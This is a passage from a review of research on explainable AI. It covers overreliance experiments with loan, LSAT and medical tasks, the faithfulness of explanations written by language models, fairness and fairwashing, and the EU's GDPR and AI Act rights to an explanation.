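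Older experiments had similar results. Schemmer and colleagues reviewed nine articles and found evidence in three that explanations made people accept more of the AI's advice. Only one had evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. In that one, a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people judged from photos whether meals exceeded a certain fat content. Examples of similar meals helped them notice the AI's mistakes, but they preferred and trusted explanations in the form of rules.

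One reason people rely too much on AI advice is that wrong advice also comes with plausible reasons. Suppose the model wrongly recommends refusing an applicant because it gives too much weight to two running loans. The chart would show the running loans as the main reason, just as it might for an applicant who really could not repay. To spot the error, the clerk would have to know how much the loans should count, which the chart does not show.

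Explanations can also direct attention away from what matters. Carton and colleagues (2020) highlighted the words that had led a model to classify online comments as toxic. The highlights tended to make people miss more toxic comments but mistakenly flag fewer harmless ones. The researchers suspected that people paid less attention to the unhighlighted text.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject advice they should have taken. A persuasive explanation could improve these people's decisions, but it could worsen the decisions of people who trust the advice more readily.

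### An experiment with loan applications

In Cau and Spano's experiment, the 288 participants practised on eight loan applications with feedback and then judged eight more without it, earning a small bonus for each correct decision. One group had no AI, and another saw the model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Each of the other four groups saw the same information plus one kind of explanation. The interface gave the model's accuracy as 83%, but the model was right about only five of the eight applications. The researchers had included extra errors to see whether people would follow bad advice.

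Cau and Spano expected feature attributions to produce the most accurate decisions, but their planned test did not confirm this. With the no-AI group as the baseline, the p-value was 0.035 for feature attributions and 0.015 for counterfactuals. Neither was below the threshold of 0.01, which they had set because they were testing several hypotheses. Direct comparisons between the groups also found no significant differences.

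The model's confidence had a much clearer effect. The odds that participants agreed with a prediction were about 3.4 times as high when confidence was high as when it was low. Participants tended to follow high-confidence predictions that were wrong and reject low-confidence ones that were right.

A follow-up analysis treated right and wrong predictions separately. Cau and Spano interpret the results as a trade-off, in which counterfactuals improve decisions overall but sometimes confuse people when the model is right. The results may be more favourable than that. If the analysis used wrong predictions as its reference category, as the labels suggest, counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of a correct decision when the model was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right. A bank would want this effect, which may occur because clerks start to doubt a refusal when they see that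 a trivial change would reverse it.

However, each participant saw only three wrong predictions, so a group of 48 people made just 144 decisions about them. A new experiment should include more wrong predictions and specify this comparison in advance.

### When explanations might help

Researchers have proposed several conditions under which explanations should reduce overreliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, distinguishes remedies that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves from those that help people understand the AI and how reliable it is.

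People may follow wrong advice because checking it takes more effort than they think it is worth. If so, an explanation should help when it makes checking much easier than doing the task from scratch. In a maze, for example, finding a way out can take minutes, but tracing a suggested route takes seconds. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found in maze tasks that explanations can reduce overreliance. A feature attribution helps a loan clerk much less, because the clerk still has to work out whether the applicant is likely to repay.

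This suggests giving people evidence they can inspect, such as the applicant's bank statements, along with the model's reasons. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more also reported relying on the system more (r = 0.26), while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on it less. These are only correlations, and sceptical people may be more likely to check the evidence.

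A system can ask people for their own answer before showing its advice, or make them request the advice. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing. Mishra and colleagues describe earlier work in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but took more effort. Cau and Spano report warnings from several studies that people who revise their first answer may just be moving towards the AI's answer, even when it is wrong.

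Making people think about a problem before they see the AI's answer does not guarantee that an explanation will help them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale but did not make them more accurate.

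**Fit with the task.** Haag's preferred account is cognitive fit theory (Vessey, 1991), which holds that people perform better when information comes in a form that suits the task, because they do not have to convert it in their heads. A clerk who must quickly approve or refuse applications may do best with the main reasons, while one advising an applicant on how to reapply may need counterfactuals. In Herm's 2023 experiment with medical images, explanations of why the model had reached its result also led to better performance than kinds that took more effort.

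The theory could explain why no kind of explanation does best on average. But it can also explain almost any result, because researchers can always say afterwards that a failed explanation did not fit the task. Haag did not rate how well the explanations fitted the tasks, so the meta-analysis does not test the theory. In a proper test, researchers would rate the fit before seeing the results, then check whether the ratings predicted them.

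Explanations can also help people decide which tasks to hand over to an AI. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts could delegate each prediction to an AI. Those who had first received an explanation of the AI's general logic judged their own ability more accurately, which led them to delegate more often and more effectively. Most of the experiments in the meta-analyses would not have detected such a benefit, because they gave people the AI's advice on every case.

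### Explanations written by language models

Language models can present a fluent argument for any answer, which makes both the possible benefit and the risk larger. After the study with 27 people, Cohen and colleagues ran two experiments in which the AI was right about six of every ten problems. One used visual puzzles and had 100 participants, and the other used LSAT questions and had 80. In both, the researchers measured how often people followed right answers and how often they replaced wrong answers with the correct one. The results for the LSAT questions were:

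| What people saw | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Seeing the model's explanations raised people's accuracy by 24 points compared with seeing its answers alone. About 16 of these points came from following more of its right answers and eight from correcting more of its wrong ones. People who saw the explanations were the only group more accurate than the AI itself, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

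The same kind of explanation did not improve accuracy on the visual puzzles. People followed 84.2% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. That correction rate was the lowest of any group, although the differences between groups were not quite significant (p = 0.055). The contrast with the LSAT questions fits the idea that explanations help when they make answers easier to check, because people can compare a written argument with the text of a question but still have to inspect the puzzle after reading a description of a visual pattern. The contrast is equally consistent with cognitive fit theory.

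The size of the LSAT result is uncertain, partly because each group had only 20 people. The two experiments also used different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzle explanations and the newer ChatGPT-5 for the LSAT, so the task may not be the only cause of the difference in results. Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for accuracy and for the correction of errors on the LSAT, which suggests a copying mistake, so the advantage in correcting errors may be less certain than it looks.

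Other experiments found more overreliance. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers check claims with either a search engine or a language model's explanations. People using the explanations were faster than those using search and about as accurate, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Longer explanations may make overreliance worse. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations increased confidence in a model's answers without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

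*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones, probably because people can check them. Inconsistencies in an explanation could also reduce overreliance when people noticed them. A developer who made the explanations read more smoothly might remove this warning sign without making the answers more accurate.

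Another approach is to have the model give arguments for both sides. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants saw a language model's guess about which of two answers was right, and some also saw its arguments for each answer. Those who saw the arguments moved less towards the guess. Someone who began undecided would on average have become 74% sure of the guess with the arguments and 83% sure without them. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments made people more accurate when the guess was wrong. They probably also make people give less weight to right guesses, so the method suits situations in which missing an error is especially harmful.

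### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

A feature attribution is calculated from the model, even if only approximately. A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reasons determined its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes how the system reached its output. An unfaithful explanation can still be fluent, sensible and even correct about the subject.

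How much it matters whether an explanation describes the model's actual reasoning depends on what the user needs to know. On an LSAT question, a valid argument shows that the answer is right, however the model found it. The expert explanations in Cohen's experiment were written for an earlier study, so they could not have described how ChatGPT-5 reached its answers, but people who read them still scored seven points higher than those who saw only the answers. In a loan decision, the user does need to know the model's actual reason. If a language model recommends refusal because of the applicant's street but gives two existing loans as the reason, the clerk will find the explanation reasonable and miss the discrimination.

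The clerk cannot detect this by reading more carefully, but the bank can test for it by submitting the application twice more, once without the running loans and once with only the street changed. If the recommendation stays the same without the loans but changes with the street, the written explanation was misleading. A single test can miss a reason that matters only in combination with others, so the bank would need to test many applications, with several changes to each.

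## People subject to automated decisions: fairness and the right to an explanation

A refused applicant may want to understand the decision, contest it, or get a different result next time, while a clerk has to judge the model's advice. The applicant usually has only a letter and cannot test the reasons in it the way a bank can.

These purposes require different information. Suppose the model counted a payment missed by someone else with the same name. To contest the refusal, the applicant needs to know that the bank's record contains this missed payment and that it affected the decision. Advice to ask for 14,000 euros instead of 20,000 might get the applicant a smaller loan, but it would not correct the error. If the record is correct, the applicant may have little to contest, and the advice could be more useful than a list of reasons.

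Only two of the 25 studies that Laato and colleagues reviewed dealt with fairness. Both measured how fair people thought decisions were, but did not have anyone contest a decision or reapply.

### Two experiments on perceived fairness

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) described fictional people who had received bad news from an algorithm, such as a refused loan or promotion, or a frozen bank account. It explained the decisions in four styles: input influence, a form of feature attribution; sensitivity-based explanations, a kind of counterfactual; case-based explanations, which are example-based; and demographic explanations, which give outcome rates for people of the same age, gender or income level.

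In the laboratory, 19 people thought aloud about 15 cases each. Several objected to judging anyone by statistics. Some accepted a refusal more readily if the explanation showed a reasonable alternative. One approved of telling a loan applicant that a higher income or a smaller loan would have led to approval. Demographic explanations, such as the statement that 1.5% of women have had their accounts frozen, gave people nothing they could act on.

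Two online experiments followed. In one, 325 people judged 12 cases each. Four groups each saw a single style of explanation throughout, and a fifth saw none. The style made little difference, with significant effects only in the loan cases, on whether the process seemed fair (p = 0.046) and whether the factors seemed appropriate (p = 0.001). In the other experiment, 65 people saw the same applicant turned down by four lenders or insurers, each using a different style. Case-based explanations consistently scored below sensitivity-based ones on both questions, and in the loan cases also on whether the applicant deserved the outcome.

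Most applicants receive one explanation at a time, so the first experiment is closer to their situation, although Binns and colleagues note that people shopping for a loan may see several. The reported tests appear to compare the four styles only with one another, not with the group that received no explanation, so they provide no evidence that explaining a decision makes it seem fairer.

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, used a real model to test whether people noticed actual unfairness. The model predicted whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend, based on data with a known racial bias. They trained one version on the raw data and another on adjusted data. The adjustment changed the model's weight for being African American from 0.177 to −0.036, where zero means no influence. Each of 160 crowdworkers saw one version and one of the four explanation styles,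 and rated the fairness of six predictions. For two of the six, changing the defendant's race reversed the prediction of the model trained on raw data.

People rated the adjusted model as fairer than the biased one, and they rated race-dependent cases as less fair than other cases (p < 0.001). The gap between these cases was wider with sensitivity-based explanations than with input influence (p = 0.02), probably because a sensitivity-based explanation could show explicitly that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction. But showing this lowered ratings only among people who already considered race an unfair factor. The third of participants who thought using race was fair or had no view did not rate the biased model as less fair than the adjusted one.

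Laato and colleagues summarise the two studies as ranking case-based explanations least fair and sensitivity-based ones fairest. The evidence for ranking case-based explanations last is modest. They scored below input influence and demographic explanations in the second study, but the differences narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06 and 0.08). Ranking sensitivity-based explanations fairest is misleading, because they drew the most negative reactions when a prediction depended on race. Those reactions count in the explanations' favour, since the prediction deserved a poor rating.

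Case-based explanations may also have scored badly because they gave people good reason to doubt the prediction, by showing how little evidence supported it. One participant objected that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom barely more than half had reoffended. Dodge and colleagues found that in 16% of their test cases, fewer than half of the identical past defendants had the outcome that the model predicted.

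Some participants in both studies rejected automated judgement no matter how it was explained. One of Dodge's participants wrote that "there needs to be a human element to the decision". A better explanation would not address that objection, but having a person review the decision might.

### Later findings on perceived fairness

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviews 175 articles, starting from a database search in September 2022. The experiments it describes had mixed results, partly because "fairness" covers several perceptions. Informational fairness is whether people feel they received an adequate account of the decision, procedural fairness is whether they feel it was reached fairly, and distributive fairness is whether they feel the outcome was fair.

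Explanations seem most likely to improve perceived informational fairness. Schoeffer and colleagues (2022) found that they could raise it even above that of explanations from human decision-makers, but Schlicker and colleagues (2021) found no such effect. Results for the perceived fairness of the process and the outcome are mostly inconclusive. Lee and colleagues (2019) suggest this is because an explanation can make people feel that they have been treated openly while also revealing something about the model that they consider wrong.

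The outcome may matter more than any explanation. Shulner-Tal and colleagues (2022) found that people tended to see negative outcomes as unfair whatever the explanation. A bank may therefore be unable to placate rejected applicants with a better refusal letter. It also cannot tell from complaints alone whether its model is unfair, since applicants may resent a correct refusal and accept an approval from a biased model.

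### Perceived and actual fairness

Whether a model is fair depends on which standard it should meet. Two common standards compare groups of loan applicants. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in each group, while equal opportunity requires the same approval rate among those in each group who would repay.

These standards can conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 80 people in the first group and 60 in the second would repay. A model that approved exactly those people would satisfy equal opportunity, because it would approve everyone who would repay in both groups. But it would violate demographic parity, because it would approve 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. To equalise these rates, the bank would have to refuse some people who would repay or approve some who would not. An applicant cannot learn these rates from an explanation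 of one refusal, and no explanation can determine which standard the bank should adopt.

Much of the literature is nevertheless optimistic. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023), for example, concludes that explainable AI strongly supports fairness. Deck and colleagues sorted such statements into seven claims and set out objections to each.

| Claimed benefit of explanations | A main objection |
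|---|---|
| They help achieve fairness in general | Fairness has conflicting meanings, and a transparent model can still be unfair |
| They let people report whether a model meets a formal standard | A model can discriminate without using a sensitive fact such as race directly |
| They let people find the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on assumptions about what is unfair |
| They let people reduce unfairness | Removing a sensitive fact can make unfairness worse |
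| They inform people's judgement of fairness | They can mislead, by accident or design |
| They make people see a system as fairer | The system may not deserve it |
| They let people apply their own idea of fairness | Common methods often give them the wrong information |

The second objection undermines the popular practice of checking how much weight a feature attribution gives to race or gender. If a loan model never receives an applicant's ethnic origin, the attribution will give ethnic origin no weight. But if the model uses the applicant's street, and the city is segregated, it can still approve one ethnic group far less often than another.

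Conversely, using a sensitive fact can make a decision fairer. Deck and colleagues give the example of admission tests, which wealthier students can afford to prepare for and retake. The same score may therefore predict different things for different groups, and a model that takes group membership into account could treat disadvantaged students more fairly.

### Hiding unfairness and exposing it

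Some critics argue that explanations can make an unfair system look fair, which researchers call fairwashing. Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) showed that a company can do this by explaining its model with a simpler one that gives similar answers but appears fairer. Slack and colleagues (2020) exploited the fact that SHAP and similar methods feed a model many altered versions of an application and observe how its output changes. A developer can design a system to detect these artificial applications and produce unbiased decisions for them, while still discriminating against real applicants.

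An individual applicant has little defence against this. Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) proved that someone who receives a single explanation from a remote system cannot tell whether it is false. A company can also mislead people with accurate explanations. John-Mathews (2022) found that some explanations reveal an unfair decision less readily than others, which gives companies an incentive to choose the least revealing one to avoid complaints. People may also be too trusting. In an experiment by Angerschmid and colleagues (2022), explanations increased trust and perceived fairness even when the scenario presented the model as unfair.

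One defense of explanations is that they also expose unfairness, as they did in Dodge's experiment. In their review, Starke and colleagues (2022) likewise note that perceived fairness fell when explanations helped people understand biased distributions.

An explanation that reveals discrimination is much better evidence of unfairness than a reassuring explanation is of fairness. If a bank's letter shows that a rejected loan applicant would have been approved if they were of another race, the applicant has strong grounds for complaint. If the letter mentions only income and existing loans, the model may still discriminate by using the applicant's street as a proxy for race, or the bank may have chosen a convenient explanation. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that explanation methods that can observe only a model's inputs and outputs cannot reliably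 certify its fairness. An auditor can check whether a bank approves two groups at different rates by counting the approvals, without using explanations.

Deck and colleagues therefore suggest that designers should often aim for perceptions of fairness that match how fair the system is, rather than for higher ones. Dodge and colleagues came close to measuring this by comparing ratings of a biased model and an adjusted one. An experiment with only one model can show that an explanation raised fairness ratings, but not whether the increase was justified.

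### Counterfactuals as advice to applicants

A counterfactual is good advice only if the applicant can make the change, can afford it, and will still benefit from it by the time of the next application. "You would have been approved with 2,000 euros more income" may fail all three tests. The applicant could earn more by changing jobs, but a model that scores long employment highly might reject the new application because the job is new. The bank might also have replaced the model by then.

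An applicant therefore needs several options that involve only things people can change, and needs to be told how long the bank will honour them. The bank also needs to check that the suggested changes make repayment more likely. One of Binns's participants worried that people would learn to game the algorithm. Reducing the loan to 14,000 euros makes it easier to repay, but an applicant could follow some other advice without becoming a safer borrower.

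Such advice can also be unfair even when a bank approves two groups at the same rate. Refused applicants in one group might typically need 500 euros more income to be approved, while those in the other need 2,000 euros more, which makes it harder for the second group to recover from a refusal. Slack and colleagues (2021) warn that a company can manipulate counterfactuals to conceal this kind of gap.

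### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people some rights over automated decisions. The CJEU's *Arrêt de la Cour (première chambre)* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, quotes the main provisions:

- Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.
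- Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and about their significance and expected consequences.
- Article 12 requires the organisation to communicate concisely, intelligibly and in plain language.

The GDPR mentions an explanation of the individual decision only in recital 71, which is part of the introduction. The introduction helps courts interpret the law but does not itself create rights, so lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to such an explanation.

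The Court answered this in its 2025 judgment in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer had a good credit score. Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secret protection exempted it from disclosing more than it already had.

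*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its ruling, states that people are entitled to an explanation that enables them to understand and challenge an automated decision. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Disclosing an algorithm is not enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. The Court suggests it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a sensitivity-based explanation.

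The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets to withhold information. An organisation that claims trade secret protection must give the information to the competent authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. This may help against fairwashing, because the organisation must describe what it "actually applied" and not a more flattering substitute. An authority with access to confidential material is also more likely to notice a substitute than an applicant who has only the organisation's letter.

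The rights under Article 22 may not cover a refusal if a clerk really makes the decision. But an organisation cannot always avoid them by putting a person at the end of the process. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The European Commission has since proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

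Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used to assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The right applies even if a human makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

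It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and the original text sets no separate date for Article 86. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules in Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including credit assessment. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so on a literal reading it already applies. But the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. A bank could therefore argue that none of its systems count as high-risk until December 2027, which would prevent loan applicants from using Article 86 before then.

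### Legal duties and what the studies tested

Binns, Dodge and most of the later experiments measured whether people found a decision fair. The law does not require that, and is more about what people can understand and do.

| What the law requires | What the two experiments tested |
|---|---|
| The person can understand which data the organisation used and how (GDPR) | Binns asked people whether they understood the process, but did not test them |
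| The person can challenge the decision (GDPR) | Nobody tried to challenge one |
| A person can intervene, at least for contracts and consent (GDPR) | Participants could not request a human review |
| The organisation explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act) | Dodge described software that advised a judge, but people rated only its prediction |

The gap in the first row matters because people's ratings of their understanding can differ from what they have learned, as the admissions experiment by Cheng and colleagues showed. The gap in the second row is larger. Binns and Dodge both asked participants to judge decisions about other people, so no participant had a personal reason to look for mistakes or plan another application.

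An experiment closer to the law would give participants an invented financial history and a refusal letter. In some cases, the bank would have used a wrong fact, such as somebody else's missed payment. Researchers could count how many people identified the error in a written objection. They could also ask people with correct records to revise their applications, and check whether the model approved the new versions. Such a test would show whether an explanation helps an applicant contest a refusal or reapply successfully, even if participants rated every version of the letter equally fair.

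## Evidence from professional practice and systems in use

A doctor who doubts an AI system's diagnosis can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, and has to answer for the result. Participants in online experiments usually have neither these options nor this responsibility, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how explanations affect professionals at work. Medicine has the most studies of professional users, but even there most of the evidence comes from interviews and prototypes, and little from systems in daily use.

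### What clinicians ask for

Laato and colleagues drew on four studies of medical professionals and concluded that these users need to know in depth why a system reached its result. The studies also recommended letting clinicians view the source data, the training data and other background information on request. The four studies had fewer than 50 participants in total, and they are better evidence of what clinicians find missing than of what improves their diagnoses.

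Doctors rarely rely on one piece of evidence. *Outlining the Design Space of Explainable Intelligent Systems for Medical Diagnosis* (Xie, Chen and Gao, 2019) reports interviews with six doctors in California about how they use patient data. The difficult cases were borderline ones, such as a very early cancer or a scan that did not confirm the doctor's suspicion. A neurologist described repeating the scan, questioning the patient again or discussing the case with colleagues. When deciding which evidence to act on, the doctors considered the harm waiting could do, the urgency, the reliability of the test, their own expertise and who would be responsible. A feature attribution does not cover any of these considerations. Xie and colleagues expected doctors to find a system more explainable if it reasoned like a doctor, but they did not test this in the interviews.

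Clinicians want to know some things about the system as a whole. In *Hello AI* (2019), Cai, Winter, Wilcox and others interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a model's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know in advance the model's strengths and limitations and what its developers had designed it to optimise. They compared this to asking a colleague for a second opinion, where it helps to know the colleague's standards. For example, a pathologist can make allowances for a colleague who tends to grade tumours severely. A model tuned to miss as few cancers as possible calls for a similar allowance because it will raise more false alarms, a tendency that an explanation of one patient's result would not reveal.

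A hospital could provide this information when it introduces a system. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, by Cai, Winter and colleagues, describes writing such training materials for an assistant that helps to grade prostate cancer. Writing them changed the team's understanding of what users needed, which is a good reason to write the materials early. But Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, said that researchers still did not know how best to introduce AI and its explanations to people without a technical background. They interviewed 12 health professionals and four students to find out more.

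Primary-care staff made more specific requests in a study by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance*. The participants, who were not specialists in balance disorders, used a prototype that suggested diagnoses for dizzy patients. They wanted four kinds of information:

- what the system's confidence score meant, where it came from and how the alternatives scored;
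- a description of the suggested disorder, including its risk factors and a typical case;
- a more detailed reason, including evidence against the diagnosis, the weight of each finding and the medical link between the findings and the disorder;
- a differential diagnosis, meaning the other disorders that could account for the symptoms.

Several of these requests are not about the model. A doctor can compare a description of a typical Ménière's disease patient with the patient in the room, even though the description does not explain why the system suggested that diagnosis. Access to source data, which Wang and colleagues recommended in *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI* (2019), has the same advantage. This fits the experimental evidence that explanations are more useful when they make an answer easier to check.

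### How patients' needs differ

Lay users often prefer short explanations, at least when a decision is uncontroversial. Clinicians can use more detail because they know what it means. A list of test results with weights may help a doctor spot a mistake, but a patient may not know which results are abnormal.

Patients also have a different purpose. If an app warns someone that a mole may be cancerous, a dermatologist would want to know which features of the mole led to the warning, to judge whether it is right. The patient has to decide whether and how soon to see a doctor, so it matters more to them how often the app's warnings are false and how dangerous it would be to wait.

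Few researchers have tested explanations on patients. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found only three such studies among 82. One concerned diabetes monitoring and another mental health recommendations for people with chronic pain. In the chronic pain study, people who were easier to satisfy in general were also more satisfied with the explanations, so a high rating may reflect the patient's disposition more than the quality of the explanation.

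Patients also differ in how much they know. Someone who has managed diabetes for 20 years may understand a chart of glucose readings better than a newly qualified doctor, so designers should be wary of assuming that patients are beginners.

### Fuller explanations and wrong diagnoses

The study by Bussone and colleagues also shows why giving clinicians the detail they ask for can be risky. The text mentions eight participants, but the results cover seven. Each participant entered the medical history, symptoms and examination results of up to eight fictional patients into the prototype, then accepted or rejected each diagnosis it gave. The prototype contained no AI, and the researchers had prepared every diagnosis in advance and made half of them wrong.

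Four participants saw fuller explanations, which listed all the facts that supported the diagnosis. The other three saw only the supporting examination results.

| | Fuller explanations | Examination results only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses accepted | 12 of 13 | 9 of 12 |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 11 of 15 | 7 of 12 |
| Right decisions overall | 16 of 28 | 14 of 24 |

With fuller explanations, participants accepted more of the system's diagnoses, both correct and wrong, but made almost the same share of right decisions. Larger experiments found a similar persuasive effect. After seeing a wrong diagnosis, one participant said, "I guess this thing knows more than me." Participants whose explanations included only examination results assumed that the system had ignored the patient's history, and some trusted it less as a result.

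Three participants accepted every diagnosis they saw, and two of them were in the group with fuller explanations. These numbers are far too small to establish that fuller explanations lead to overreliance. But a later study of clinical decision support, *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (2023), compared four kinds of explanation and found that explanations in general could lead to overreliance.

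Confidence scores seemed to have little influence on the clinicians, who accepted 21 of 26 high-confidence diagnoses and 18 of 26 low-confidence ones. In the loan experiment by Cau and Spano, confidence had a much clearer effect on whether people agreed with the model. The two results may not conflict, since people in both studies agreed more often when confidence was high, and 52 decisions by seven people are too few to rule out a large effect. The clinicians may also have had trouble using the scores, because four of them did not understand what the percentage meant.

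### What 82 healthcare studies measured

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues searched five databases in May 2024 and narrowed 13,860 records to 82 user studies. They included only studies of systems with a working AI model and computer-generated explanations, which rules out mock-ups like the one Bussone and colleagues used. In 75 of the studies, the users were mainly people with medical training, including students. The most common purpose, in 50 studies, was to support decisions such as diagnoses.

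| Outcome | Studies that assessed it |
|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 |
| Trust | 30 |
| Performance on the task | 23 |
| Confidence in one's own decision | 22 |
| Speed | 12 |
| Satisfaction | 11 |
| Willingness to give the system control | 2 |

The last row covers what Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues call reliance, which they define narrowly. They put studies of how much people changed their decisions, or how often they agreed with the system, under a different heading. At least ten studies measured one of these, so there is more research on whether clinicians follow advice than the two studies in the last row. Those two are also weak evidence about behaviour, because in one, researchers asked doctors whether they would be willing to give the system decision power, and in the other, the subject came up in interviews.

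Understanding was the most common outcome, but researchers usually measured it by asking people whether they understood. Only two studies used questionnaires to test how users thought the system worked, and neither was among the 75 that mainly involved medically trained users. The difference between perceived and actual understanding matters in medicine too. In a study of software for diagnosing cervical cancer, most experts found the charts easy to read and could identify the most influential factors, but they did not understand how the model behaved.

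Studies also disagreed about who benefits from explanations. Of four studies that related experience to performance, one found no difference between groups. In another, senior doctors did better than junior ones, while in a third, junior doctors did better without explanations. The fourth found that explanations helped experienced users most, and that the least experienced did worse with them than with AI advice alone. If that result holds up, hospitals should not assume that explanations will protect beginners from a system's mistakes, because beginners may learn a medically wrong reason that an expert would recognize as wrong.

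Most of these results need larger studies to confirm them. The studies had an average of 34.5 users, and 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues consider such samples too small for meaningful conclusions and recommend thorough interviews when few clinicians are available.

### Explanations of cancer scans

Many explanations produced by medical AI are never tested with users. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 that applied explainable AI to scans such as mammograms, CT and MRI. In 178 of them (48%), the researchers reported no validation of the explanations.

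| Validation of the explanations | Studies |
|---|---|
| None reported | 178 |
| Judgement by experts or users | 104 |
| A mixture of methods | 74 |
| Quantitative measures | 10 |
| Comparison with clinical or biological knowledge | 8 |

Some studies appear in more than one row, so the numbers add up to 374. Even where researchers reported validation, it was often weak. The quantitative measures mostly assessed the model's predictions, which can be right even when the explanations are misleading.

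Expert judgement has a different weakness, in that it can favour explanations that hide a model's problems. Researchers usually asked doctors whether an explanation agreed with how they would reason about a scan. A heat map, for example, is meant to colour the parts of the scan that influenced the model. If it covers the tumour, a radiologist will probably approve of it, even if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. If it correctly shows that the model relied on a label in the corner of the scan, the radiologist may reject it as implausible, although it has exposed a serious fault.

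The choice of explanations also seems to reflect what is easy to produce. In 305 of the studies, researchers used methods that explain a model after its training. Of these, 163 used heat maps or other visualisations and 111 used scores for the importance of each feature or region. Only seven used text and six used examples. A heat map can direct a radiologist to a suspicious area, but it does not give the evidence against cancer or identify other conditions that might look similar. The primary-care staff wanted these kinds of information. Radiologists may need them less, since they can inspect the area themselves.

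The number of studies in such reviews depends heavily on the selection rules. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* included 14 studies from a search up to January 2026, while Fotopoulos and colleagues counted 46 on mammography by the end of 2024. Another team's rules could therefore give a quite different share of explanations that lack validation.

### From prototypes to daily work

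Researchers are increasingly building explanations into systems meant for doctors, but it is unclear how many of these systems are in use. Fotopoulos and colleagues found that 45 of the 371 cancer imaging studies they reviewed reported integration into a decision support system. The share rose from 11 of 171 studies in 2017–2023 to 34 of 200 in 2024. One passage in the review describes these 34 as deployed in clinical work, but according to the abstract, few of the 45 were deployed. Another 69 studies from 2024 only discussed possible or planned integration.

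Tests of products on the market do not fill this gap. Fotopoulos and colleagues cite a review of more than 900 AI-enabled medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, including 717 for radiology. The available documents showed that 33 (5%) of the radiology devices had been tested prospectively, meaning on new cases instead of old ones. The documents showed that 56 (8%) had been tested with a person working with the system, which is necessary to find out what an explanation does for a radiologist.

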